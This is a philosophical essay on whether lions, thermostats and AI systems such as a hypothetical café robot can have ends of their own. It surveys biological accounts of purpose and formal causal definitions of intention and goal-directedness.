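Lions act for ends, so not all ends can come from design unless somebody designed lions. As Okrent explains in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Thomas Aquinas argued that things in nature act for ends, that nothing acts for an end unless someone designed it to, and that natural things must therefore have a supernatural designer. Aristotle would have rejected the premise about design. He thought a fetus develops as it does in order to become an organism of a certain type, even though nobody designs the way it develops.

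Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, prefers to treat AI as an extension of human action. When someone uses a program to translate a letter, her purpose runs through the whole process, and the training data reflect the purposes of the people who wrote them. This describes a tool in use well. It fits the robot less well if the café goes bankrupt and the robot keeps clearing cups at night, because the robot is no longer extending anyone's action.

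Noller also distinguishes between realising a purpose given by something else and realising a purpose one has given oneself. An end can be a system's own without being self-given. The lion didn't give herself her hunger, and if a system had to choose its ends for them to be its own, she would have no ends of her own and people would have few.

Cappelen and Dever list several possible sources of an AI system's purpose without endorsing any of them. The purpose could come from the designers' intentions, as Popa thinks, or belong to the people and the machine as a whole, which is close to Noller's view. It could also depend, more as it does for the wasp, on what promotes the system's own survival or its equivalent. They would choose the source that gives interpreters the most knowledge. This is a sensible way to decide how to interpret a bank's credit-scoring program, their main example, but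 it makes the purpose depend on what is useful to interpreters. Whether something helps a system survive doesn't depend on interpreters, and Okrent had already based an account of ends on survival.

### The lion and the iron bar

Okrent compares a lion with an iron bar. Both respond to their surroundings, and the bar rusts in damp air more reliably than the lion crouches when she sees a buffalo. Laws about iron explain why the bar rusts, but the lion's response depends on whether she is hunting.

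In *Rational Animals* (2007), he set out what it takes for behaviour to have a goal. If a lion crouches for the sake of staying hidden, then on his account:

1. She is an organism of a certain type.
2. Organisms of that type have an intrinsic goal, such as staying alive.
3. They typically achieve this goal by first staying hidden, which they do by something like crouching.
4. She crouches because she is at the stage of her life process at which lions typically do this.

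These conditions don't mention an inner representation of a buffalo, so ends can come before mental content, as Okrent wanted. They also explain how a cat crouching at an empty mousehole can have the goal of catching a mouse, since cats typically feed themselves this way. Okrent thinks goals come in systems, and he compares them to numbers. Nothing could be the number 6 without a 5 before it and a 7 after it. Similarly, staying hidden is a goal only as a step towards killing and eating.

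He also holds that anything that acts for ends must achieve most of its immediate goals, or it would die. Lions fail to catch most of the prey they chase, but they achieve many smaller goals on the way, such as reaching the long grass without alerting the herd.

By these standards, the thermostat has no end of its own. Nothing it does keeps it working, and it would probably last longer if it never switched anything on. The wasp and the lion both have ends of their own, but only the lion has the flexibility that Okrent requires for beliefs and desires. The wasp that learned the smell of TNT seems to fall between his categories. According to Garson, Okrent accommodated such cases in *Nature and Normativity* (2018) by distinguishing three kinds of organism. Bacteria can't learn from mistakes, some animals learn by conditioning, and others can also infer what their actions are likely to bring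 about. On this account, only the third kind has genuine beliefs and desires.

The robot adapts and corrects its mistakes, as the lion does, but it may lack the intrinsic goal that even the wasp has. Okrent argues that nothing can act for reasons unless it first acts for goals the way simpler organisms do. If the robot has no such goals, its flexibility doesn't give it beliefs or desires.

Okrent's later paper narrows what he left open in 1996. He now thinks only "organic agents" can act for ends, so a machine would have to be something like an organism to have any intentions, and perfectly imitating human behaviour wouldn't be enough. He may not have changed his mind, since in 1996 he was working out what followed from Heidegger's view, not from biology. On the later view, a system that runs on formal rules could still act for ends if it were an organism.

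Okrent doesn't discuss machines in that paper, and the view of artefacts that Garson reports from the 2018 book is about tools, which get their norms from social roles. The thermostat would presumably get its norms the same way. It is less clear what Okrent would say about the robot, because, unlike a hammer, it looks for its own electricity.

The account fits people less well. A hunger striker's end is plainly her own, although pursuing it may kill her. Okrent accepts that people often act on principle to their own detriment, and he argues that highly social animals do better if they regulate their conduct by principles. This might explain why creatures with such ends exist, but it implies that an end can be someone's own without serving her survival, provided that she is the right kind of creature. So we can't deny that carrying cups is the robot's own end just because the cups do nothing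 for the robot.

### Need and the candle flame

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that living things have purposes because they have needs. An animal keeps its form while the matter in its body constantly changes, and it has to take in new matter or die. Jonas used this to argue against the feedback theory of purpose. A feedback machine, such as a thermostat, still exists when it is switched off, but an organism exists only as long as its metabolism continues.

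The contrast isn't quite that sharp. Tardigrades, tiny animals that often live in moss, can dry out until their metabolism almost stops, then revive when they get wet years later. But an active tardigrade still has to feed itself, and one that starves won't revive when food arrives. The robot, however, can sit with a flat battery for a year and carry cups as well as before once someone recharges it.

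A candle flame also has to keep burning to exist. Its matter changes from moment to moment, its heat melts the wax that feeds it, and it needs oxygen. Garson uses the flame as an objection to Okrent's account of organisms. In that account, an organism is a system that adapts its behaviour to changes in its surroundings and whose parts interact in a way that perpetuates it. The solar system also perpetuates its pattern, but Okrent excludes it because it doesn't adapt. A flame does adapt, within limits, for example when someone blows on it gently. Yet there is no right or wrong way for a flame to behave. If so, neither persistence nor need, in the sense in which a flame needs oxygen, is enough for having an end.

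One way to exclude the flame is to ask what a system makes. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) explains that flames and hurricanes keep going while energy flows through them, whereas organisms use some of the energy to build constraints, which are structures that channel the flow. Each constraint helps produce at least one other, and others help produce it.

A cell is his main example. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold into working enzymes or assemble into membranes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The membranes maintain that composition by controlling what passes through them. Biologists call this circular dependence organisational closure. A flame doesn't have it, because the flame needs a wick to channel melted wax to it but doesn't make wicks, and it gradually burns the one it has.

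Organisational closure distinguishes the wasp and the lion from the flame. One reason it matters to having ends is that it lets us say what a part is for without mentioning an observer. A cell's membrane keeps the fluid right, which helps produce the membrane, so a membrane that leaks has gone wrong by a standard that comes from the cell. This explains malfunction well, but it less obviously explains acting for an end, because an oak tree has organisational closure too. Okrent thinks that plants do act for goals, even though they have no beliefs or desires.

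### A machine that keeps itself going

Jaeger argues that algorithms can't be agents because they don't make themselves. On his view, an agent can set its own goals. Organisms can do this because they produce and maintain themselves, and their first goal, which nobody gave them, is to keep doing so. An algorithm's instructions, data, objectives and computing environment all come from outside, so it acts only on behalf of someone else. According to Jaeger, this applies equally to language models, because their makers set them the task of completing text. More parameters or a robot body wouldn't change that.

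Jaeger also points out that engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same computer can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its genes code for the enzymes that read genes, and those enzymes fold into the right shape only in the fluid that the whole cell maintains. Jaeger grants that a program can imitate self-production, and researchers have written programs that redefine their own rules. But he thinks any algorithmic simulation of an organism will be incomplete.

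Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, had already replied to the claim that only living things have motives of their own. They consider a bacterium a rule-following system, like a program, because it does only what its state and the forces on it determine. Yet beings for whom things matter evolved from such organisms. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that following rules excludes having ends of one's own, as is the fact that human bodies obey laws of nature. But it doesn't answer Jaeger, who accepts that organisms obey the laws of physics. He thinks algorithms lack the ability to make themselves, which a bacterium has.

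Botelho and colleagues propose instead that a system must see itself as having goals and recognise how things affect those goals. They wrote a program that starts with no notion of a goal and observes itself in action. It learns which state it could be described as trying to reach, what each action requires and changes, and which steps have to come first. It can then explain what an action contributed to reaching the goal. They call the resulting concerns "cold" because the program has information about what is important to it without feeling anything.

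A program that watched itself in the corridor, where the coin was always next to the wall, couldn't tell from its record whether it was going for the coin or the wall. Botelho and colleagues also allow that a system might see itself as having goals that don't determine its behaviour. Such a system is only interpreting itself, and it may be wrong. Their requirement that a system see itself as having goals also seems too demanding, because a lion doesn't need to see herself that way to hunt.

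A machine that keeps itself going is a harder test for Jaeger's argument. The café robot can recharge itself, but it can't replace a worn wheel. Suppose the program of a later model directs it to make all its own parts from scrap, including the tools it makes them with and the chips that run the program. The café is on an island, and when the owners close it and leave, the machine carries on.

Nobody has built such a machine, but the description isn't contradictory. The machine's software directs the making of the hardware that runs it, which is a version of the circle Jaeger found in the cell. The machine also produces real parts, so his doubts about simulation don't apply. If this is enough for organisational closure, his argument counts against present machines but not against every possible machine that follows rules. Jaeger could accept this and call the machine an organism. He expects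 general intelligence, if anyone creates it, to come from a biological laboratory.

Popa could say that the machine still serves its makers' project, but it is hard to see what this explains once they have lost interest. If a storm then damages the workshop, the damage threatens the machine's existence but doesn't frustrate anyone else's plans.

If self-maintenance is what makes ends a system's own, then mending the workshop is one of the machine's own ends. If the machine also keeps carrying cups to the sink, which doesn't help it survive, that looks like a remnant of what its makers wanted. But the hunger strike doesn't help the striker survive either, and her end is her own. Perhaps the difference is that she has weighed the strike against other things she wants and would give it up for a good enough reason. Self-maintenance doesn't explain that difference, which concerns how one end fits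 with an agent's other ends.

The case changes again if the owners stay and supply electricity only in return for clean cups. The machine then gets the energy it needs by carrying cups, as a carthorse gets its oats by pulling a cart. Its survival would depend on carrying cups, which would be a reason to count this as its own end, at least if it would stop when cups no longer brought it electricity. People also look after a hammer because it is useful, but the hammer doesn't do anything to get that care.

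### Selection and training

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan explained what a thing is for by what earlier things of its kind did that helped produce more of them. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and reproduce. Earlier hearts also thumped, but that isn't why there are hearts now. Theories that explain mental content by biological function can use the same idea. In an example from Cappelen and Dever, cats represent birds partly because cats that could do so ate better and had more kittens.

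This account gives the wasp and the lion purposes without a designer, but it doesn't distinguish a system's own ends from derived ones. Manufacturers copy thermostats that keep rooms at the right temperature and stop making those that don't. So a thermostat also exists partly because of what earlier thermostats did, though its end seems to be derived.

Training by reward looks a lot like a history of selection. Cappelen and Dever describe the training of a network that assigns credit scores. Its designers give it an old case and measure its error by how far its output is from a human assessor's verdict. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network has its present weights because weights like these reduced the error. Similarly, the café robot heads for the sink because heading there raised its score. This fits Wright's requirement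 that behaviour done for an end occurs because of what it tends to bring about.

Millikan allows that trial-and-error learning can give an animal's behaviour a purpose, though the animal has only one brain. So training might also give a system's behaviour a purpose, even if it adjusts a single set of weights rather than selecting among rival organisms as evolution does.

It is less clear *what* purpose the training gave the robot. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about frogs. A frog's ancestors survived by eating flies, but if every small, dark, flying thing around them was a fly, they also survived by eating small, dark, flying things. The robot's score might have risen when a sensor under the sink registered a new weight. If only cups set off the sensor during training, the robot's training history doesn't show whether its end is to deliver cups or to set off the sensor.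 Experiments can show what the robot does when it can do one without the other, but on Millikan's theory its purpose depends on the history.

In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Okrent offers a more basic reason to doubt that training could give a machine its first end: something counts as a reward only for an agent that already has goals. He argues that to be rewarded is to get what one wants or, for a simpler organism, what it needs. The wasp's trainers gave it sugar, which it was already seeking, while the robot's makers only used a number to adjust its weights. If Okrent is right, only the wasp learned something.

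A follower of Millikan can reply that selection doesn't have to reward anything. Lions whose ancestors hunted well exist because those ancestors left more cubs, not because evolution gave the ancestors something they wanted. In the same way, training might give the robot an end even if the score had no value to the robot.

The makers chose what to score, but that doesn't show that the resulting end is theirs. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd, and some sheepdogs also try to herd ducks or children. The farmers' choices help to explain this urge, but it is now the dog's own, and it may be a nuisance to her owner. But the dog's ancestors had ends of their own before anyone bred them for herding, while the robot seems to have had none before its training. So the example shows that an end people select for need not remain theirs, but not that selection can give an end to something that had none.

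Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment tests whether history matters at all. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. Swampman walks and talks as the man would have, but he has no ancestors. On Millikan's theory, his heart isn't for pumping blood and he has no beliefs or intentions. Millikan had accepted this consequence for an accidental double in 1984, but Cappelen and Dever call it an arguably bad result. Davidson also denied that Swampman has thoughts, but because he hasn't learned anything, not because he didn't evolve. For example, Swampman seems to recognise the man's friends but has never met them.

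If the lightning produced a lion instead, she would be hungry, stalk the nearest buffalo, and starve if she never caught one. It is hard to believe she wouldn't be trying to catch it. Okrent's account allows for this if being a lion depends on how her body works, but not if it requires having lions for parents. If the swamp lion is trying to catch the buffalo, an end doesn't need a history of selection. In any case, she would soon acquire a history of her own by repeating the moves that worked.

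A thermostat that formed by accident in the swamp seems different. Even if it clicked whenever the mist cooled, there would be no temperature it *should* maintain, just as there was no right answer for the calculator that fell from the sky. Removing the history therefore seems to remove derived ends but not a lion's own ends.

The same test gives a less clear result for the trained robot. An accidental duplicate with the same weights would look for cups, carry them to any sink it found, and go back for those it dropped. No maker or trainer would have given it that end. Someone who thinks flexible, persistent behaviour is enough for an end will say the duplicate is trying to deliver the cups. The best reason to deny this is that the duplicate, unlike the swamp lion, loses nothing if it fails. But this isn't conclusive, because a person can also try to do something and fail without being physically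 harmed.

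## Formal definitions of intention and goal-directedness

An exact definition of trying, or at least of intending, would make it easier to decide whether the accidental duplicate of the café robot is trying to deliver cups. Logicians and computer scientists have proposed several. Most of these definitions apply to an agent already assumed to have beliefs and preferences, and specify which results of its actions it intends. A few start from behaviour or causes alone, and only these could refute Okrent, who holds that no formal rules define what it is to have intentions.

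### Plans and persistent goals

Much of this work goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a desire combined with a belief. On his account, an intention commits a person to a plan that is still incomplete. A man who decides on Monday to repaint his door on Saturday has to work out when to buy the paint. He also has a reason to turn down a trip on Saturday, and he won't normally reconsider the decision every morning.

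Bratman also used these roles to separate what people intend from what they merely expect. Suppose the man expects the smell of the paint to annoy his neighbour. He doesn't intend to annoy her, because he wouldn't look for another way to do so if she went away for the weekend, and he wouldn't reject a paint for being odourless.

Bratman's account is partly about what people do and partly about what they should do. If the man knows he needs paint and never plans how to buy any, he is being irrational, but he may still intend to paint the door.

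The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned some of these ideas into a formal logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They took beliefs and goals as given, where an agent's goals are whatever holds in all the futures it has chosen to pursue. They then defined a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

1. *p* comes true later in every future it has chosen,
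2. it believes that *p* isn't true yet, and
3. it won't drop the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of doing it while believing, just beforehand, that one is about to do it. The belief requirement rules out doing it by accident. A second version of the definition lets the goal depend on a further condition, so that, for example, someone who intends to paint a door can give up the goal if he sells the house.

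The third clause describes what the agent *will* do. If the man drops his plan on Wednesday on a whim, then by this definition he never had a persistent goal, and so never intended to paint the door. Bratman could say that the man did intend to paint it but gave up too easily. In making intention precise, Cohen and Levesque replaced a norm that people can break with a condition that they either satisfy or don't. Okrent objects to this exchange of "should" for "will".

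Their logic also has trouble with side effects. A patient wants a filling and believes that fillings hurt, so every future he has chosen contains pain. The pain is usually not a persistent goal, because he would drop it if he heard about anaesthetics. But if he never hears about them, the pain stays in his chosen futures until the drilling hurts, and he meets all three conditions for a persistent goal. To exclude the pain from his persistent goals, we have to consider what he would have done if he could have had the filling without it.

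### The bell and the coin

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention using counterfactuals of this kind. Roughly, someone intends a result if she would have acted differently had her action not affected it.

For example, suppose a woman values a coin on the far side of a hall at 10, and each step she takes subtracts 1. Path A takes three steps and crosses a loose board that rings a bell, but she doesn't care whether it rings. Path B takes five steps and is silent. Path A is therefore worth 10 − 3 = 7, path B is worth 5, and staying put is worth 0. She takes path A, which gets her the coin and rings the bell. To find out which of these outcomes she intended, we suppose, for each in turn, that it would have happened whatever she did.

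| | Path A | Path B | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| The bell rings anyway | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| She gets the coin anyway | 7 | 5 | 10 |

If the bell were going to ring anyway, she would still take path A, so the ringing was a side effect. If she were going to get the coin anyway, she would do better to stay where she was, so she intended to get the coin.

The published definition is more complicated. It takes as given a set of causal models, which specify how some variables depend on others, the probability the agent assigns to each model, and her utility for every complete outcome. It also needs a *reference set* of alternatives with which to compare her action. She intends to affect the variables in a set O by doing *a* if there is a set O′ that includes O and meets two conditions:

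1. E[u(*a*)] ≤ max E[u(*a′*, with O′ as *a* would make it)], where the maximum is over the alternatives *a′* in the reference set.
2. No smaller set contained in O′ satisfies the first condition.

In the example, let the reference set contain path B and staying put. With O′ = {coin}, the first condition is 7 ≤ 10, which is true. The only smaller set is the empty one, for which the condition is 7 ≤ 5, which is false. She therefore intends to affect whether she gets the coin. With O′ = {bell}, the first condition is again 7 ≤ 5, which is false. The set {bell, coin} satisfies the first condition, but so does {coin} alone, so the second condition excludes the bell.

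The sets matter when someone has several reasons for acting. Suppose hearing the bell is worth 4 to the woman, so path A is now worth 11. She would still choose path A if the coin were hers anyway, because staying put would give her only 10. She would also choose it if the bell rang anyway, because her best alternative would be path B at 9. But if she would get both anyway, staying put would give her 14, and she would give up path A. The smallest set that changes her choice is {bell, coin}, so she intended both, which seems right.

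What counts as intended also depends on the reference set. In the case where the woman doesn't care about the bell, we can treat the number of steps as a separate result. If that number were fixed at three whatever she did, path B would be worth 7, as much as path A. So with path B in the reference set, she intended to keep the walk short. If path B is the *only* alternative in the set, she didn't intend to get the coin, because path B gets it too and would still be worth only 5 if the coin were guaranteed. This matches how we would explain her choice. She took path A rather than path B because it was shorter, and rather than staying put because she wanted the coin. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that what someone intends depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

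So far the definition covers only which variables someone intends to affect. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death. They therefore add that someone intends a variable to take a particular value only if she considers that value a possible result of her action and no other possible result has a higher expected utility. By this standard, a person who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize. They concede that "hopes" would be a better word than "intends" here.

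### Intending a result only where one causes it

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a more serious fault in this last step. They imagine a program that recommends videos and gets its highest score when a user falls asleep with the app running. The program can't make anyone fall asleep. But because this is the best result it considers possible, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the program intends people to watch only when they are asleep, and that it doesn't intend the watching it actually causes.

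Their own definition ties each intended result to particular *settings*, where a setting specifies every chance factor in the model. An agent follows a policy π, a rule that fixes its choice in each situation. It intentionally causes the results O in setting *e* if there are a set of variables Y that includes O, a set of settings for each variable in Y, and an alternative policy π̂ in the reference set, such that:

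1. *e* is among the settings chosen for each variable in O,
2. E<sub>π</sub>[U] ≤ E<sub>π̂</sub>[U, with Y as π would make it in the chosen settings], and
3. neither Y nor any of the sets of settings could be smaller.

The original example has only one setting, and the calculation is the same as before. To add a second setting, suppose that on one day in five a friend will bring the woman the coin wherever she is, and she has to choose before she knows whether today is such a day. Path A is still worth 7 and path B 5, but staying put is now worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. If she were sure of getting the coin on the other four days as well, staying put would be worth 10. Guaranteeing the coin on the friend's days would add nothing, because she gets it then anyway. So she intentionally causes herself to have the coin on an ordinary day, but not on a day when the friend brings it.

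Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes a result, its decision is an actual cause of that result in the agent's own model of the world. They also prove that a causal path must run from the decision through the result to something the agent values. For example, if a person's action rings a bell but nothing she values depends on the bell ringing, she did not ring it intentionally.

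### Failures, means and mistakes

Okrent's first observation was that people can act for an end that never comes about. Suppose the woman digging for a pipe thinks there is a 50% chance that it is under her lawn. Finding it has a utility of 10 for her and the effort of digging has a utility of −3, so digging has an expected utility of 2, compared with 0 for leaving the lawn alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that she intends to find the pipe even if it isn't there, because finding it is the best outcome she considers possible.

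On Ward and colleagues' definition, a woman digging for a pipe intentionally causes herself to find it in the settings where it is there. In the settings where it isn't, she finds nothing, which she didn't intend. We can still use the definition to identify what she was digging for, but only from the cases where she succeeds. That is reasonable for an attempt that might have worked. The definition is harder to apply to an inventor who can't imagine exactly how her perpetual-motion machine would work, because it requires a model in which the machine works.

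Under both definitions, what an agent intends depends heavily on how we divide the outcomes into variables. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, studying has a utility of -1 for a student, but it gets her good grades, worth 10, and the grades get her a job, worth another 10. Studying is therefore worth 19 overall. If she had the job anyway, not studying would give her only 10. If she had the grades anyway, the job would follow, and not studying would give her 20. So she intends to get the grades but not the job, though she wants the job just as much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment and assigning the value of the grades to that. She then intends to get the job after all, although only our description of her has changed. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same answers for both models.

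Davidson's climber is another test. He wants to drop his partner, and the desire unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if the agent had an alternative and expected none to be better. They argue that the climber didn't let go intentionally, because by then he had no alternative. This is a sensible description of the case, but it comes from whoever builds the model, who has to decide that a frightened man has one option and a calm man has two. The definition therefore doesn't explain what it is for a desire to cause an action in the right way, and relies instead on the modeller to list the agent's options correctly.

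The requirement that no alternative be better also rules out too much, because people often do foolish things intentionally. Tom overtook recklessly to impress Ayesha, though he knew that this wouldn't impress her. He had a better option by his own standards, so the definition implies that he didn't intend to overtake, but he plainly did.

### Looking for intentions in behaviour

We can apply these definitions only if we know what an agent believes and how much it values each result. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition that doesn't require this knowledge. We bring about a result independently of the system and see whether its policy changes. If it does, and no smaller intervention would have changed it, the system behaviourally intended that result. For example, the woman in the hall stays put if somebody hands her the coin but still takes path A if somebody else rings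 the bell, so she behaviourally intended to get the coin but not to ring the bell.

The policy has to change, not just the behaviour. If somebody warms a room with a stove, the thermostat stops switching the heating on, but it still follows its rule of heating the room when the temperature falls below twenty degrees.

They prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and utilities if the system chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and abandons its original policy whenever the alternative is at least as good. They acknowledge that the behavioural definition otherwise covers a very broad range of systems, and that it suits a system better the more closely that system resembles a rational agent.

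In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, Compagno (2024) proposes a similar experiment, drawing on Anscombe. He points out that all the effects of an action occur together, so even complete knowledge of causes doesn't show which effect somebody was aiming at. Practising a sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer, and it also wins some of them medals. If we guess that they do it to be fit, their aim may instead be an earlier effect (losing weight), a later one (living longer), or one on a different branch (medals). He suggests interfering with an effect to test whether it was intended. If we bar athletes from competitions and they train as much as before, they probably weren't training for medals.

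Compagno removes an effect, whereas Ward and colleagues supply it without the agent having to act for it. The two methods give the same result for the woman who doesn't care about the bell. Without the coin, path A would be worth −3, and she would stay where she was. But they give different results for the woman who likes the bell. Path A is still worth 4 − 3 = 1 to her without the coin, and 7 without the bell, so she takes it either way. Removing one effect at a time would suggest that she intended neither. It seems better to supply the effects, and to supply several together.

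### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

A different approach is to measure how well we can predict a system by assuming that it has a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To measure how strongly the mouse is directed at the cheese, they give the cheese a utility of 1 and its absence −1. They then consider a family of imaginary mice that choose each direction *d* in situation *s* with probability

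P(*d* | *s*) ∝ exp(β · E[U | *d*, *s*]),

where β measures competence. A mouse with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always goes for the cheese. The best match for the real mouse is β = log 2, which also makes it go towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to the mouse's choices is −0.50. For random guessing it is −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69.

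A system scores zero for anything it can't affect, and it scores lower for an easy goal than for a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach the corner of a grid without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the best policy's score fell because more of the other policies would also have reached the target.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure allows β to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they mention that it could be given a negative score instead.

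The measure doesn't solve the problem of the ball in the bowl, though. If we list rolling left and rolling right as the ball's options, the ball scores 0.69, as much as the perfect mouse, because it always takes the option that leads to the bottom. The measure compares the goal only with random guessing, so it doesn't account for the fact that gravity predicts the ball's motion just as well as a goal does.

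Laurent Orseau and colleagues had made a more demanding comparison in 2018, in *Agents and Devices*. They asked whether a system's behaviour is more probable if the system is an agent pursuing some goal or if it is a device. They gave simpler goals more weight. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the observed behaviour has a probability of 1/8 for an agent and 1/32 for a device, the probability that the system is an agent rises to 4/5. This method could classify the ball as a device, as long as the devices considered include one that rolls downhill.

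Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose rating AI systems from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and averaging the ratings. They say the proposal still needs validation, and they intend it to guide oversight, not to make a metaphysical claim. It also couldn't serve as a definition of having intentions. A system that scored 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else would average 3.2, which falls in the second-highest of five levels (at least 3.0 but below 3.6). On Okrent's view, though, a system with no purpose has no intentions.

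### Would the system adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that Orseau's method considers only a system's actual behaviour, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could count as an agent that wants to stop the water. The method also works badly when a system makes only one simple choice, because describing that choice in terms of a goal is no shorter than describing it directly. They propose instead that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

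Their example is another mouse in a row of three squares, this time on ice. The mouse reaches the side it sets off towards with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it sets off to the left, its chance is 0.3. Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slides to the opposite side with probability 0.75. Setting off to the left now gives it a 0.7 chance. If the mouse learns this over many trials and starts going left, its choice depends on where that choice leads.

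Kenton and colleagues also test what the mouse values for its own sake by making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up and then changing the ice again. If the mouse no longer adjusts, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. By repeating such experiments for every pair of variables, their algorithm identifies which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. They prove that the algorithm is correct if, among other things, every agent in the system always makes the best choice available to it.

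This definition excludes the ball in the bowl, which would roll the same way if we sawed off the bottom. It also excludes the thermostat, which would still switch on the device in a cold room if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Most systems trained by reward are also agents when considered together with their training. The policy no longer adapts once training stops, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

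This definition comes very close to Wright's condition that behaviour done for an end occurs because of where it leads. The two machines in the corridor had identical tables of moves, but one had learned its table and the other had drawn it at random. Neither machine adapts now, so neither is an agent by itself. But the learning process would have produced a different table if the moves had had different effects, whereas the random draw wouldn't have. The machines therefore differ in how they got their tables, even though their programs are the same.

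It also settles whether the robot that formed by accident in a swamp is an agent. If the robot can't learn, it isn't an agent, and neither is the robot together with the lightning, because the lightning would have produced the same robot whatever the effects of carrying cups. If the robot can learn a new way to get cups to the sink when the old one stops working, it is an agent in its own right. The swamp lion is also an agent, because she can learn.

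The definition fits simple organisms less well. An insect whose reactions are entirely fixed would count as an agent only when considered together with its evolution. Okrent thinks that even bacteria act for ends, and it seems odd to say that an insect looking for food is pursuing something only if we include its ancestors.

Other formal accounts don't depend on how a system came about. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) interprets a machine's internal states as beliefs about hidden facts that bear on a decision problem. Even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation, in which its "actions" affect the imagined surroundings but not the real ones. This may be a useful notion of processing information as an agent would, but it isn't a notion of acting for an end, because a machine with no outputs doesn't act.

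### One behaviour, many goals

All these methods share a problem with inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out a system's goals from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that if every result is worth zero, every policy is equally good, so any behaviour is perfectly rational for a system that has no preferences among results.

The problem gets worse if we don't assume that the system is rational. Suppose a machine always goes to the side where a coin lies. More than one combination of a goal and a decision rule would produce this behaviour.

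| Goal | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| To get the coin | Choose the best option |
| To avoid the coin | Choose the worst option |
| None | Go to the coin's side, whatever the goal |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | Choose the best option |

When the coin always lay next to the wall, we could find out more by moving it. That doesn't help here, because each combination predicts the same action wherever we put the coin.

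In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that there is more than one way to divide a policy into a goal and a decision rule. They also showed that choosing the simplest combination doesn't reliably pick out the true one. The strange combinations in the table are no more complicated than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that identifying the true combination requires some normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply.

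MacDermott and colleagues avoid the last row of the table by measuring goals only with respect to variables other than the system's own actions. If they included those actions, every system without a random element would get the highest possible score for doing what it does. But the observer chooses to exclude them. The second row also still applies, so a mouse that flees the cheese scores as highly as one that seeks it.

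Looking inside the machine would often help settle the matter, since it may store a description of the coin and calculate how to reach it. But a program doesn't always determine what its numbers stand for. Suppose a route-finder adds up a number for each road and picks the route with the smallest total. We would naturally take the numbers to be distances. But the same program could run on the same numbers in a machine whose goal was to find pleasant roads. If the numbers measured pleasantness, that machine would always pick the least pleasant route. To call the first machine's choice right and the second's wrong, we need to know what each should be doing.

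This gives Okrent only limited support, because he needs a program to leave open whether the system has a goal at all, and most of these combinations differ only in which goal it has. The third row is the only one without a goal, and it probably doesn't describe a real alternative. If a machine keeps reaching the coin however we change the effects of its moves, saying that it doesn't want the coin but follows a rule that takes it there seems to add little.

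### Being a carpenter

A carpenter may build a house for the sake of being a carpenter. On Blattner's reading of Heidegger, being a carpenter is never something she completes. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals clearly don't fit this case, because they require the agent to believe that it hasn't yet achieved the goal, and she knows she is already a carpenter.

Utilities can at least describe a goal that has no finishing point. In the decision problems that MacDermott and colleagues use, utility can accrue at every step, so we could assign some to each day that the woman works as a carpenter. But the counterfactual test then fails in a different way. To find out whether she intends to be a carpenter, we would have to suppose that she will be one whatever she does. We could suppose this about having the finished house, because somebody could give it to her, but not about being a carpenter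 if that consists partly in working as one.

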